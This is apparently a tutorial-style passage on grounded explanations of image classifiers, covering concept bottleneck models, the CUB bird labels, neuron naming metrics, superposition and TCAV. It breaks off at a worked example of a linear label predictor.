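# Grounded explanations of classifier decisions: naming, checking and correcting the concepts behind a prediction

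## What a grounded explanation claims

A classifier is a computer program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes, such as species of bird. Modern classifiers learn to do this from labelled examples, but they store what they learn as a large set of numbers, and nobody can read the reason for a single answer from those numbers. A grounded explanation gives a reason in terms of features that a person can look for in the input, for example "This is a cardinal because it has a red belly and a black face." Anyone who has the photograph can look for these features without knowing how the program works. In medicine, the feature might be a bone spur on a knee x-ray. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, imagine a radiologist who wants to know whether the model would still predict severe arthritis if it had not found the spur.

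The sentence about the cardinal contains three separate claims. The first is that the bird in the photograph has a red belly and a black face (*presence*). The sentence also implies that the classifier has an internal number that stands for "red belly" and rises and falls with red bellies, not with something else (*meaning*). Finally, the word "because" implies that the answer "cardinal" depended on that number (*use*).

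Any one of these three claims can be false while the other two are true. Suppose a classifier has a good "red belly" score and relies on it, and in a photograph of a sparrow, a red maple leaf hangs in front of the bird's belly. The leaf raises the score sharply, the classifier predicts "cardinal", and the explanation cites a red belly. The claim of presence is false because the sparrow has no red belly. The other two claims are true because the score still tracks red bellies in nearly every other photograph and the prediction did depend on it.

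Suppose a photograph shows a male cardinal in full view. Its belly is red, and the classifier relies on the score named "red belly". But nearly every red-bellied bird in the training photographs also had a pointed crest, and the score has come to track the crest instead. Painting the belly blue would not change the score, so this is a failure of meaning. A failure of use would occur with the same cardinal if the score tracked red bellies perfectly but the classifier recognised cardinals by their thick orange beaks. Setting the "red belly" score to zero would then leave the classifier's answer unchanged. The user reads the same words about a red belly in all of these cases, and so cannot tell from the words alone which claim is false.

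Failures of meaning and use occur in real models. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (CUB is a set of bird photographs), Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) examined classifiers meant to decide from named features. In one type, part of the information behind the answers bypassed the named scores. In another, the scores for wing and tail features responded mostly to the bird's head. They also point out that a wrong meaning interferes with correcting the model. If the "curved beak" score actually follows general signs of the species, the rest of the classifier has learned to treat it as evidence about the species. A person who inspects the beak and enters the right value is then supplying a number that the classifier does not use as a measure of beak shape.

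The idea of recognising things through named features dates from around 2009. *Describing Objects by their Attributes* (Farhadi, Endres and colleagues, 2009) proposed to shift recognition "from naming to describing". *Learning to detect unseen object classes by between-class attribute transfer* (Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling, 2009) used a table of 85 attributes to recognise animals for which the system had no training images. *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification* (Kumar, Berg and colleagues, 2009) compared faces using classifiers for describable traits such as age.

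Whether a classifier detects the concept it is named after was a problem from the start. Farhadi and colleagues noticed that the wheels in their photographs of cars, buses and motorbikes always appeared with metal, so a "wheel" classifier might learn "metallic" and then fail on a wooden carriage. In the human labels for their training images, "wheel" and "metallic" had a correlation of 0.71 (1 would mean that they always go together). In a second set of images, with different objects, the correlation was only 0.17, but the outputs of their two attribute classifiers correlated at 0.56, as if the old association still held. They then restricted the "wheel" classifier to image features that separate, say, cars with visible wheels from cars without, since both are metallic. The correlation between the outputs fell to 0.28, still above the 0.17 in the labels.

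### From pixels to a class

A neural network, the usual kind of image classifier today, passes the image through a series of layers. Each layer turns one long list of numbers into another, and the numbers in between are the network's internal activations. The last layer is usually linear, which means that it computes a score for each class by multiplying every activation by a learned weight and adding up the results:

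$$s_c = b_c + \sum_j w_{c,j}\, a_j$$

Here $s_c$ is the score of class $c$, $a_j$ is the $j$-th activation, $w_{c,j}$ is the weight that connects $a_j$ to $s_c$, and $b_c$ is a constant. The classifier predicts the class with the highest score.

Activations normally have no names. In this field, a concept is a property with a name that people understand, such as "curved beak", and a concept score is the number a model gives for how strongly the concept is present in an input. If the $a_j$ in the formula are concept scores, readers can calculate how much each named concept adds to a class score. Suppose "red belly" scores 0.9 and has a weight of 2 for "cardinal", while "black face" scores 0.8 and has a weight of 1. The belly then adds 1.8 to the cardinal score and the face adds 0.8. This arithmetic largely settles use, at least for the last layer, but it doesn't help settle meaning, because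 the results would be the same if the number labelled "red belly" actually came from a crest detector.

A classifier built around such scores from the start is called a concept bottleneck model. Terminology varies. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 100 works on these models, calls the scores "concept activations" and uses "concept grounding" to mean the step of learning to detect a concept in the data.

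The standard tool for an existing classifier is a probe, a second, small model that learns to predict some property from the classifier's activations. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews how language-model researchers use probes, for instance to see whether a network's activations contain the grammar of a sentence. The linear version goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), whose experiments showed that a linear probe separates the classes increasingly well at deeper layers. To probe for "red belly", a researcher collects activations for photographs with and without red bellies and fits the probe to tell them apart. If the probe succeeds on new photographs, the activations contain information about red bellies. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, warns that this does not show that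 the model uses the information when it decides.

Probes need labelled examples of every concept. Vision-language models avoid this need because they learn from images paired with text and can score how well any phrase fits any image. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) describes the best-known of these models, CLIP, which was trained on 400 million pairs of images and text. A researcher can type "a bird with a red belly" and get a concept score without labelling any photographs. Here again, the score may not measure what the phrase means.

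### The bird photographs and their labels

Much of the research on grounded explanations uses one dataset, known as CUB, which Wah, Branson and colleagues (2011) describe in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*. They gathered 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species from the photo-sharing site Flickr, with about 60 photographs for most species. They took 312 yes-or-no attributes from an online tool for identifying birds. The attributes fall into 28 groups, such as belly colour, which has 15 options. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, marked which attributes each photograph showed. Five workers per photograph also clicked on the positions of 15 body parts, such as the beak and the tail, and noted which parts were visible. The dataset records the median of their clicks. Researchers can use these positions to check whether a "red belly" score depends on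 the belly at all.

The attribute labels are less reliable than the part positions. For each photograph, a single worker with no expertise in birds supplied them, along with a certainty from 1 (cannot see it) to 4 (definitely). Koh and colleagues note that one worker might call a belly red and another might call it rufous. To reduce this noise, they took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crow photographs have the label "black wings", every crow photograph gets that label. They then dropped any attribute that fewer than 10 species had after the vote, which left 112 of the 312. Most research on concept bottleneck models has used this processed version.

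The vote produces class-level labels, which are the same for every photograph of a species, while the workers' original ticks are instance-level labels, which belong to one photograph each. A class-level label may not match what a particular photograph shows. Male cardinals are red and females are mostly brown, so if most of the photographs show males, photographs of females get the label "red belly" too, as do photographs taken from behind, where the belly is hidden.

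Saralajew and colleagues found that the two sets of labels agree for about 82% of photograph-attribute pairs. Some of the disagreement arises because workers sometimes ticked body and tail attributes for a photograph that shows only the head. But keeping only the labels that workers were surest of raises agreement to just 84% or so, so hesitant guesses explain little of the gap. Confident mistakes are harder to rule out because only one worker labelled each photograph. The rest of the disagreement comes from features that are out of view and from variation within a species, which the vote removes.

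Class-level labels also make a shortcut possible. Since all photographs of a species share one list of attributes, a model that recognises the species can get every concept right without examining the parts of the bird that the concepts describe. The bird models of Koh and colleagues got about 97% of the class-level concept labels right, whereas a model that agreed with the workers on every photograph would have got only about 82%. High concept accuracy on these labels is therefore weak evidence that the scores measure the concepts they are named after, and may even be a reason to doubt it.

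### Evidence for the answer, or an account of the computation

"Because it has a red belly" might defend a classification, as a birder might defend someone else's identification without knowing how that person reached it, or it might report what happened inside the classifier. In *Generating Visual Explanations*, Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016) illustrate the difference with the western grebe, a water bird. An introspective explanation would cite the high activation of "filter 2", a unit inside the network, while a justification would cite the bird's red eyes. They chose to produce justifications because these may be more useful to people who know nothing about computer vision. In *Grounding Visual Explanations*, Hendricks, Hu and colleagues (2018) called this kind of explanation rationalisation.

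The 2016 system shows that a rationalisation can have little to do with the classifier's reasons. Its sentence generator receives features of the image and the predicted species. Hendricks and colleagues trained it to reproduce the sentences people had written about each photograph, and rewarded it for sentences from which a separate program could guess the species. The first objective favours sentences that fit the picture. The reward favours details that set the species apart, so it favours "red eye" over "white neck", which an albatross could also have. Nothing compares the sentence with the computation that led to the prediction, so at best the features it names are present in the image.

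An explanation can even mention a feature that isn't present in the image. If most cardinals in the training data have black faces, the generator can learn to mention a black face whenever the predicted class is "cardinal", whether or not the image shows one. Hendricks and colleagues described this problem in 2018 and added a "phrase-critic", a model that scores how well the phrases of an explanation match the image.

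Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's plausibility, meaning how convincing people find it, from its faithfulness, meaning "how accurately it reflects the true reasoning process of the model". They think it is dangerous to confuse the two. In their example, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the program's actual reasoning. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst outcome.

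They argue that asking people to rate explanations therefore cannot measure faithfulness, since people who already understood the model would not need the explanation. Showing that users do better with explanations than without them does not measure it either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words in a text when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted words and would make better decisions, though the highlights have no connection with how the system reached its answers. This argument seems right, and it means that much of the evidence that sounds impressive in a paper's abstract does not show that an explanation is faithful.

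A grounded explanation is faithful if its claims about meaning and use are true, even if its claim about presence is false. The explanation for the sparrow behind the maple leaf was faithful because the classifier registered a red belly and used it in its decision. The explanation was wrong about the bird, and that error would help anyone trying to find out why the classifier had made a mistake. A rationalisation generator that wrote "brown bird with a short beak" would have described the sparrow correctly without helping to explain the mistake.

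Jacovi and Goldberg caution that a model whose designers call it "inherently interpretable" has to pass the same tests as any other, since the label is only a claim until someone has checked it. This applies to concept bottleneck models. They also expect no explanation to be perfectly faithful, because an explanation simplifies the model and will always differ from it on some input. They would rather researchers report how faithful a method is, and on which models or inputs, than look for a single counterexample to reject it.

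### Why a heat map does not name a feature

The most common explanations of image classifiers are heat maps, or saliency maps, which use no words and colour the pixels that mattered most to the answer. Some methods hide parts of the image and record how the output changes, while others calculate how sensitive the class score is to each pixel. Because a heat map comes from the classifier itself, it seems like a natural way to support a written explanation. *Attentive Explanations* (2016) presents a system that produces both. For a picture of a skier, it gives the sentence "He is on a snowy hill wearing skis" as a justification, and a map of where the system attends as an introspective explanation.

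But a heat map shows where the evidence for a prediction is, not which feature the classifier used there. *Visual-TCAV* (De Santis, Campi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a golf ball. A heat map can show that the classifier relied on the ball, but not whether it used the round shape, the dimples or something else, because all of these occupy the same pixels. Similarly, a bright patch on the cardinal's belly is compatible with "red", "plump" and "finely feathered". The person looking at the map picks one of these, generally the one a person would have used. The choice is plausible, but the map doesn't support it over the others.

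Concept scores have the opposite problem. Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026) observe in *ConEx* that a concept bottleneck model shows what it has detected but not where. A score of 0.9 for "yellow beak" names the concept but doesn't show whether the model found anything yellow at the beak.

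## Finding named concepts inside an existing classifier

Most image classifiers learn from class labels alone. Their training data contains the word "cardinal" but not "red belly", so anyone who wants a grounded explanation has to find the named concepts after training. Without changing the classifier, researchers can pick one of its internal units and look for a name that fits, or pick a name and look for a matching pattern in the activations. They can also trace a single decision back to the units that produced it.

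### Naming a unit

A unit is usually one neuron, which produces one activation $a_j$ in the class score formula. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses the word for any part of a network that turns an input into a single number, including a weighted sum of several neurons or a concept score.

To name a unit, a researcher runs the network on a large collection of images and selects the ones that activate the unit most. A person or a language model then looks for something these images share and proposes a name. The most common check is to show the same images to paid raters and ask whether the name fits.

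Oikarinen and colleagues show what is wrong with this check by means of a unit that responds to pets. Their test collection has six images: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The unit is active for the first three. Let $A$ be the set of images that activate the unit and $C$ the set of images that a proposed name fits. Three ways to score the name are

$$\text{recall} = \frac{|A \cap C|}{|A|} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|A \cap C|}{|C|} \qquad \text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap C|}{|A \cup C|}$$

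Recall is the share of the unit's activating images that the name fits. Precision is the share of images fitting the name that activate the unit. IoU (intersection over union) divides the number of images in both sets by the number in at least one of them.

| Proposed name | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

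For a unit that activates on pets, "animal" has perfect recall because every pet is an animal, and "dog" has perfect precision because every dog activates the unit. Only IoU ranks "pet" above both.

Raters who see only the most activating images measure recall, because they never judge the images that leave the unit inactive. Suppose a unit responds to male cardinals but no other birds. All of its top images show red bellies, so the raters will approve the name "red belly", even though the unit doesn't respond to other red-bellied species. An explanation that used this name would misstate what the unit detects.

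Oikarinen and colleagues turned the example into two tests for the metrics. The missing-labels test starts from the correct labels for a unit and deletes half of the positive ones at random, which makes the concept too narrow. The extra-labels test doubles the number of positive labels by adding them to random images, which makes the concept too broad. A sound metric should give the damaged labels a lower score. To pass, a metric's score had to drop by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of units. The researchers ran the tests on real units from vision and language models and on simulated units that matched a concept perfectly.

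Five of the 18 metrics passed: IoU, the F1-score (which combines precision and recall), correlation, cosine similarity (which is like correlation but does not subtract the averages first) and AUPRC (the area under the precision-recall curve). Recall did not drop for any unit in the extra-labels test. Precision dropped for only 46% of the real units in the missing-labels test.

Plain accuracy failed both tests because most concepts are rare. If a unit responds to 5 images out of 10,000 and the extra-labels test adds 5 wrong labels, accuracy falls only from 100% to 99.95%, while IoU falls from 1 to 0.5. Koh and colleagues also used accuracy to score the concepts in the bird models from the previous section. For an attribute that only just passed their filter, present in 10 of the 200 species, a model that answers "no" to every photograph is right about 95% of the time.

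Even a good metric can mislead if the test images are chosen badly. To save money, some researchers evaluate a name on a small sample, half from the unit's top images and half random. On such samples, correlation detected the extra labels for only 60% of real units, against nearly 100% on an ordinary sample, because the large share of top images makes it behave more like recall. Another shortcut is to generate images of the concept and check whether the unit responds to them. This favours names that are too narrow, because the other images in the test may also contain the concept without being labelled for it.

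Oikarinen and colleagues also compared the metrics on units whose correct name is known, such as the output unit for each class. They measured how consistently each metric ranked correct names above wrong ones, where 1 is perfect. Correlation scored highest at 0.88, while recall scored 0.67. Cosine similarity scored close to correlation, but it is sensitive to a unit's average activation, so correlation on an ordinary sample seems the best default.

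Even that is limited by the images. If red bellies and crests always occur together in the collection, the two names get identical scores on any metric. Oikarinen and colleagues present their tests as necessary but not sufficient for a reliable metric.

### Whether one unit can carry one name

All of this assumes that the unit has a single meaning. The standard counterexample is a neuron in InceptionV1, an older image classifier, that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, so "cat face" and "car front" are each too narrow a name for it. Anthropic (2023) cited this neuron in arguing that neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding, because many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs.

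The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network that has more concepts to store than neurons uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts. If so, there is little point in naming individual neurons. Many researchers instead train a second model, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the activations as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They then name those features.

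In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its evidence. He works at the interpretability company Goodfire and had helped produce some of that evidence. He starts with InceptionV1, where he and others had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer. He retrained the network with architectural improvements that are now common, keeping its size and training data the same, and judged 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer easily interpretable. He also found that smaller versions draw coarser distinctions, for example with one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network has several. Superposition would predict that smaller versions mix more unrelated things.

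His estimate for language models comes from preliminary audits of one model, Qwen3-32B. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each a pole. Roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. He acknowledges that these figures are imprecise, since they depend on how many weak activations one includes and what one counts as a single job.

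The second condition matters a lot. In Cammarata's account, many neurons that seem to mix meanings started with one meaning and gradually added others. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself" as well. That history makes the neuron less arbitrary, which counts against superposition. But an explanation still can't cite the neuron as a single feature, because "do it yourself" does not contain "iy", and a reader told to look for one may find only the other.

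Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, who are Cammarata's co-authors at Goodfire, tested written descriptions of neurons in another language model (*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, 2026). Given a neuron's description, a judge model could tell passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because the judge might also do well if a neuron for dogs were described as "animals", since most random text mentions no animals. Oikarinen and colleagues found the same weakness in recall. In a harder test, Tigges and colleagues switched the neuron off and put back activations simulated from the description alone. Where the neuron fires strongly, this undid 73% of the repairable damage. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

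*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published by Anthropic in November, examines what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in a Llama model pushes the output towards "John" both when the text concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and when it concerns John the Evangelist. Although this neuron responds to both software and scripture, its effect on the output has one plain meaning. Across the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

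So the two sides are partly measuring different things. Someone who wants to know how a network computes its answer may be content with a name for the output, but a grounded explanation has to name something in the input. A reader cannot find "John" in a passage about password crackers that never mentions him. Shone and Dunlap's result is therefore encouraging about use but does little to solve the problem of meaning.

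Other work also favours neurons over learned features. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a language model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with sparse autoencoder features. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) suggests that both sides may be right, but about different parts of the model. She expects superposition in the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads and adds to, but not in the neurons, partly because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference.

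The most direct objection so far is that nobody could read a list of all the neurons involved, even if each had a perfect name. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measures how many neurons 23 open models need for each token (a piece of text about the length of a word) if their prediction error may rise by no more than 2.9%. From the smallest to the largest model in the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to test the figure of 90%.

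Most neurons in current models probably do something that a person can describe. The evidence that a short name precisely predicts a neuron's behaviour is weaker, and nearly all of it concerns language models. The retrained InceptionV1 is encouraging for image classifiers, but an existing classifier may have the old architecture's problems, so each name still needs its own score.

A clearly named neuron may not be the best available detector of the concept it is named after. In *Part 2* of their work, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used single neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally beat keyword search but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Someone who already knows which concept they care about may do better by combining many neurons.

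### Testing a concept that the user chooses

Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, or TCAV, is the best-known way to find named concepts inside an existing classifier. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, designed it so that users with little technical knowledge could ask questions such as whether stripes matter to a network when it recognises zebras. The network's training labels don't need to mention stripes.

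The user first collects examples of the concept, such as photographs of striped objects, and a set of random photographs. In some experiments, Kim and colleagues used as few as 30 examples of the concept, taken from a search engine. The network processes both sets, and each photograph's activations at one chosen layer define a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. A linear classifier then finds a flat boundary between the striped points and the random ones. The concept activation vector (CAV), written $v$, is perpendicular to this boundary and points to the striped side.

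The next step asks how the score for "zebra" would change if the activations moved a tiny distance in that direction. For an image $x$ with activations $f(x)$, and with $h_k$ for the rest of the network up to the score of class $k$, the sensitivity is the directional derivative

$$S(x) = \nabla h_k(f(x)) \cdot v$$

If $S(x)$ is positive, a little more "stripes" would raise the zebra score for that image. The TCAV score is the share of zebra images for which $S(x)$ is positive. A TCAV score near 1 means that a little more of the concept would almost always raise the class score, and one near 0 usually means that it would lower the class score. A direction with no consistent influence would give a TCAV score of 0.5.

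Even a random set of photographs yields a CAV, so having a CAV doesn't show that a concept is meaningful. Kim and colleagues therefore repeated the procedure, typically 500 times, with a new batch of random photographs each time. They kept a concept only if a t-test showed that its average TCAV score differed from 0.5. In two widely used image classifiers, they found that red mattered for classifying fire engines, stripes for zebras, and Siberian huskies for dogsleds. The last result suggests that recognising a dogsled depended partly on the dogs in front of it.

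*α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between whether a network encodes a concept and whether it uses it. The method addresses both questions. How well the linear classifier separates concept examples from random ones indicates whether the network encodes the concept, and the sensitivities indicate whether the network uses it. A probe addresses only whether the concept is encoded.

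A TCAV score does not show that the concept is present in an image. The derivative describes the effect of a small change, so an image of a zebra in thick fog can have a positive sensitivity to stripes even though none are visible. The score also does not measure how much the concept matters. A concept that raises the zebra score by a trivial amount in every image gets a TCAV score of 1, the same as a concept that decides the answer.

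What the vector means is also uncertain, because it picks up whatever the examples have in common. When Kim and colleagues trained a CAV on pictures of CEOs and used it to sort pictures of stripes, the top three were pinstripes, presumably because CEOs wear suits. They suggested using such sorting to expose biases in a set of examples. The result also implies that a test of the "CEO" concept may partly measure the classifier's response to suits.

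### Why TCAV scores vary, and what the repairs fix

Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, studied how CAVs depend on the random photographs. With the same network and the same concept examples, a user might get a TCAV score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next, and so reach opposite conclusions about whether the concept matters. Wenkmann and Garreau proved, under mild conditions, that the variance of the CAV falls roughly as $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of random examples, so doubling $N$ roughly halves the variance. They confirmed this on images, text, tables and combined data. The result is useful because random photographs are easy to obtain, whereas a typical concept in Broden, a widely used labelled collection, has only about 50 examples.

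The TCAV score may not converge even when the concept vector does, because the score counts only the signs of the sensitivities. If a concept has no influence on a class, the true sensitivity is zero. More data brings the estimate closer to zero, but it is still as likely to be positive as negative.

The effect is easiest to see at the layer just before a linear output. There the class score is a weighted sum of the activations, so its gradient, and therefore $S(x)$, is the same for every zebra image. The TCAV score can then only be 0 or 1, and for a neutral concept it switches between them from one run to the next.

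The usual remedy is to average the scores over many runs, as Kim and colleagues recommended. Schnoor and colleagues point out that this has a cost: dividing a fixed supply of examples among many runs leaves fewer for each, so every single CAV becomes noisier. Their own method, α-TCAV, spends all the examples on one CAV and replaces the yes-or-no vote with a graded one:

$$\text{TCAV}_\alpha = \text{average over images of } \Phi(\alpha\, S(x))$$

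$\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and passes through 0.5 at zero. The parameter $\alpha$ sets the curve's steepness. With $\alpha = 10$, sensitivities of 0.01 and −0.01 count as 0.54 and 0.46, instead of 1 and 0 as in the original method. A sensitivity of 0.3 still counts as almost 1. As $\alpha$ grows without limit, the curve approaches a step and the score approaches the original one.

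Schnoor and colleagues derive two settings for $\alpha$, assuming that the quantities involved are normally distributed. One uses a single CAV to reproduce the average that many runs would give, with no more variance. The other turns each vote into the probability that the true sensitivity is positive. Both seem clear improvements for borderline concepts, which users are most likely to be unsure about. However, a probability of 0.99 that stripes have a positive influence does not show that the influence is large.

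These repairs deal with chance, but a CAV can be stable and still point in the wrong direction, which adding more random photographs would not correct. Wenkmann and Garreau summarise earlier findings by Nicolson and colleagues (2025) that CAVs overlap with those of related concepts, differ from layer to layer, and depend on where in the image the concept appears. Ramaswamy and colleagues (2023) found that two sets of examples for the same concept can produce vectors with little in common.

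Kim and colleagues had already proposed a partial solution for overlapping concepts. The user compares striped objects with dotted and meshed ones instead of with random photographs. Features that all three textures share no longer help to separate them, so the vector has to reflect what is particular to stripes. However, the user has to guess the likely confusions in advance, and any they miss remain in the vector.

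Noise distorts the direction in a less obvious way. For example, a layer might have two neurons, one that responds to stripes plus the brightness of the image and one that responds to brightness alone. The best way to detect stripes is to subtract the second from the first, which cancels the brightness, so the linear classifier learns the direction $(1, -1)$. If the score for some class increases with the second neuron and depends on nothing else, its derivative along $(1, -1)$ is negative, and under TCAV, stripes appear to count against the class. But adding stripes to an image would change only the first neuron and leave the class score unchanged.

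The direction that separates best may therefore differ from the direction in which the concept moves the activations. Pattern-based CAVs, which Pahde and colleagues introduced in 2025, are meant to capture the latter. A simple version subtracts the average activations of the random photographs from those of the concept photographs. In the example, average brightness is the same in both sets, so the result is $(1, 0)$ and the derivative is correctly zero. Wenkmann and Garreau also cite an average speed-up of 46 times for this calculation. However, it does not correct for overlap, so if the striped photographs are brighter on average, the vector will include brightness.

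### Explaining one decision

A TCAV score describes a whole class, so it doesn't explain the classifier's answer for a birder's single photograph. VisionLogic explains single predictions by going back to individual units. It ranks the units by how much each adds to the winning class's score, which is simple arithmetic when the last layer is linear. It then looks for the smallest set of top-ranked units that preserves the prediction.

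Suppose the network classifies a photograph as a cardinal, and two units stand out. Unit 17 adds 4 to the score for "cardinal", 5 to "summer tanager" (a red bird without a crest) and nothing to "blue jay". Unit 52 adds 3 to "cardinal", nothing to "summer tanager" and 4 to "blue jay", which has a crest but is not red. Unit 17 alone would make the answer a tanager, and unit 52 alone would make it a blue jay. Together they give "cardinal" 7 points, "summer tanager" 5 and "blue jay" 4, so the two units are enough and the explanation can leave out the rest.

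VisionLogic then turns each unit in the set into a predicate, a statement that is either true or false, by setting a threshold on its activation. The decision can now be written as a rule: if units 17 and 52 are both on, the bird is a cardinal. To find out what the units respond to, VisionLogic removes parts of the image and checks which predicates switch off. If covering the breast and belly turns off unit 17 and covering the top of the head turns off unit 52, a person might name the units "red underside" and "crest".

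This procedure gives its strongest evidence about use. The sums show that the chosen units suffice for the answer, given the network's own weights, but not that they were necessary, because the units left out might have produced "cardinal" by themselves. The thresholds also discard information. A unit just above its threshold and one far above it count the same in the rule but not in the network, so the two can disagree about other photographs. A user needs to know how often they do.

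The names are the weaker part of the explanation. Covering the belly, like a heat map, shows where the evidence for unit 17 lies but not which feature of the belly it is. Covering part of an image can also disturb a unit for reasons unrelated to the feature underneath. Choosing between "red underside" and "plump" requires scoring how well each name matches the unit's activity across a large collection of photographs, including ones that leave it inactive. Both names may fit poorly, because training shaped unit 17 to help separate the classes and did not require it to match a word that birders use.

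## Building a classifier that decides through named concepts

A builder can avoid having to guess what a unit represents by choosing named concepts before training. In a concept bottleneck model (CBM), one layer has a unit for each named concept, training pushes each unit to match its concept, and the model predicts the class from that layer alone. Koh and colleagues introduced the present form of the model and named it in 2020. The attribute classifiers of 2009 had much the same structure, but ordinary neural networks, which go straight from pixels to class, soon became more accurate. Whether a modern CBM can match their accuracy depends mainly on its list of concepts and on what the builder does when the list leaves something out.

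### Where the list comes from

Knab and colleagues distinguish "semantics", deciding which concepts a model should have and what they mean, from grounding, learning to detect those concepts. Most builders choose the names first and then train a detector for each, while others look for recurring patterns and name them afterwards. The distinction is useful for comparing how much effort different approaches take, because a source of concepts that saves effort often helps with only one of these tasks. For example, a language model can produce the phrase "curved beak" in a second, but this doesn't provide any examples of curved beaks.

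Expert attributes provide both the concepts and their labels on each image, but collecting them takes a lot of work. For knee x-rays, Koh and colleagues used ten features that radiologists had graded on each image, such as the narrowing of the joint space. For birds, they used CUB, a dataset with about 3.7 million yes-or-no attribute labels. Classifying butterflies would require a new set of attributes and labels. Knab and colleagues add that people may not know the complete list of concepts in advance.

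Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, showed that the concept labels can come from other images. They classified CIFAR-100, a dataset of everyday photographs in 100 classes, using 170 concepts such as "snow", "stripes" and "blurriness" from the Broden collection. To tell malignant skin lesions from benign ones, they used eight concepts from a separate dermatology dataset, including the "blue-whitish veil" that can indicate melanoma. Each concept needed only 50 pairs of images. On CUB, an ordinary CBM needed 20 times as many annotations to reach similar accuracy. However, the builder can use only concepts that somebody has already labelled, and only on images similar enough to the labelled ones for the detectors to work.

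Written lists remove even this requirement. The builder asks a language model for the typical features of each class, and a vision-language model such as CLIP scores every image against every phrase. This takes almost no human effort, but the language model works from the class names, not the photographs. In *Caption Bottleneck Models*, Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026) found that other researchers' CUB models included concepts about where a bird breeds or what it eats, which no photograph could confirm. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also note that CLIP can score concepts like "red" and "thorns" but is less reliable on specialist ones like the blue-whitish veil.

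In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026) instead take yes-or-no labels from an object detector. For each training image, they run the detector only on the concepts that the language model listed for that image's class. In their main experiments, they label every other concept as absent. If the language model lists "red belly" for the cardinal but omits it for the summer tanager, every red-bellied tanager in the training images is labelled as not having a red belly.

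A builder can check a list before training anything. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, score each image against the whole list with a vision-language model, keep the 100 highest scores and convert them into probabilities $p_j$ that add up to 1. They then compute the entropy

$$H = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j$$

which is low when a few concepts stand out and reaches its maximum, about 4.61, when all 100 score the same. On ImageNet100, a set of everyday objects and animals, a language model's list averaged 3.66, a list of terms from Roman law 4.50, and random strings of letters 4.57. On CUB the expert attributes averaged 4.31 and Roman law 4.49, which is not much of a difference. The bird attributes are obviously relevant to birds, so this result probably reflects the vision-language model's weak grasp of bird anatomy. The measure tests the list and the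 scorer together.

Builders can extract concepts from a trained network's activations instead of starting with a list. One design trains a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's activations and names each feature after the closest word in a large vocabulary. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) also takes this approach, and its method beat three earlier designs across 11 datasets. Naming the extracted features raises the same problems as naming the units of an existing network, and Knab and colleagues warn that there can be thousands of features, too many for anyone to inspect.

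### From concept scores to a class

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) has two parts. The concept predictor $g$ turns an image $x$ into concept scores, and the label predictor $f$ turns the scores into a class, so the prediction is $f(g(x))$. Koh and colleagues build a CBM from an ordinary network by resizing one layer to have one unit per concept. They then add a term to the training objective that penalises the difference between each unit's output and its concept label.

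Suppose a model uses three concepts to choose between two species. For one photograph, the concept predictor gives "red belly" 0.9, "curved beak" 0.2 and "black wing" 0.8. The label predictor is linear, with no added constants.

| Concept | Score | Weight for A | Adds to A | Weight for B | Adds to B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| red belly | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.80 | 0.5 | 0.45 | +1.35 |
| curved beak | 0.2 | −1.0 | −0.20 | 3.0 | 0.60 | −0.80 |
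| black wing | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.20 | 1.0 | 0.80 | +0.40 |
| Total | | | 2.80 | | 1.85 | +0.95 |

The softmax function converts the two class scores into probabilities:

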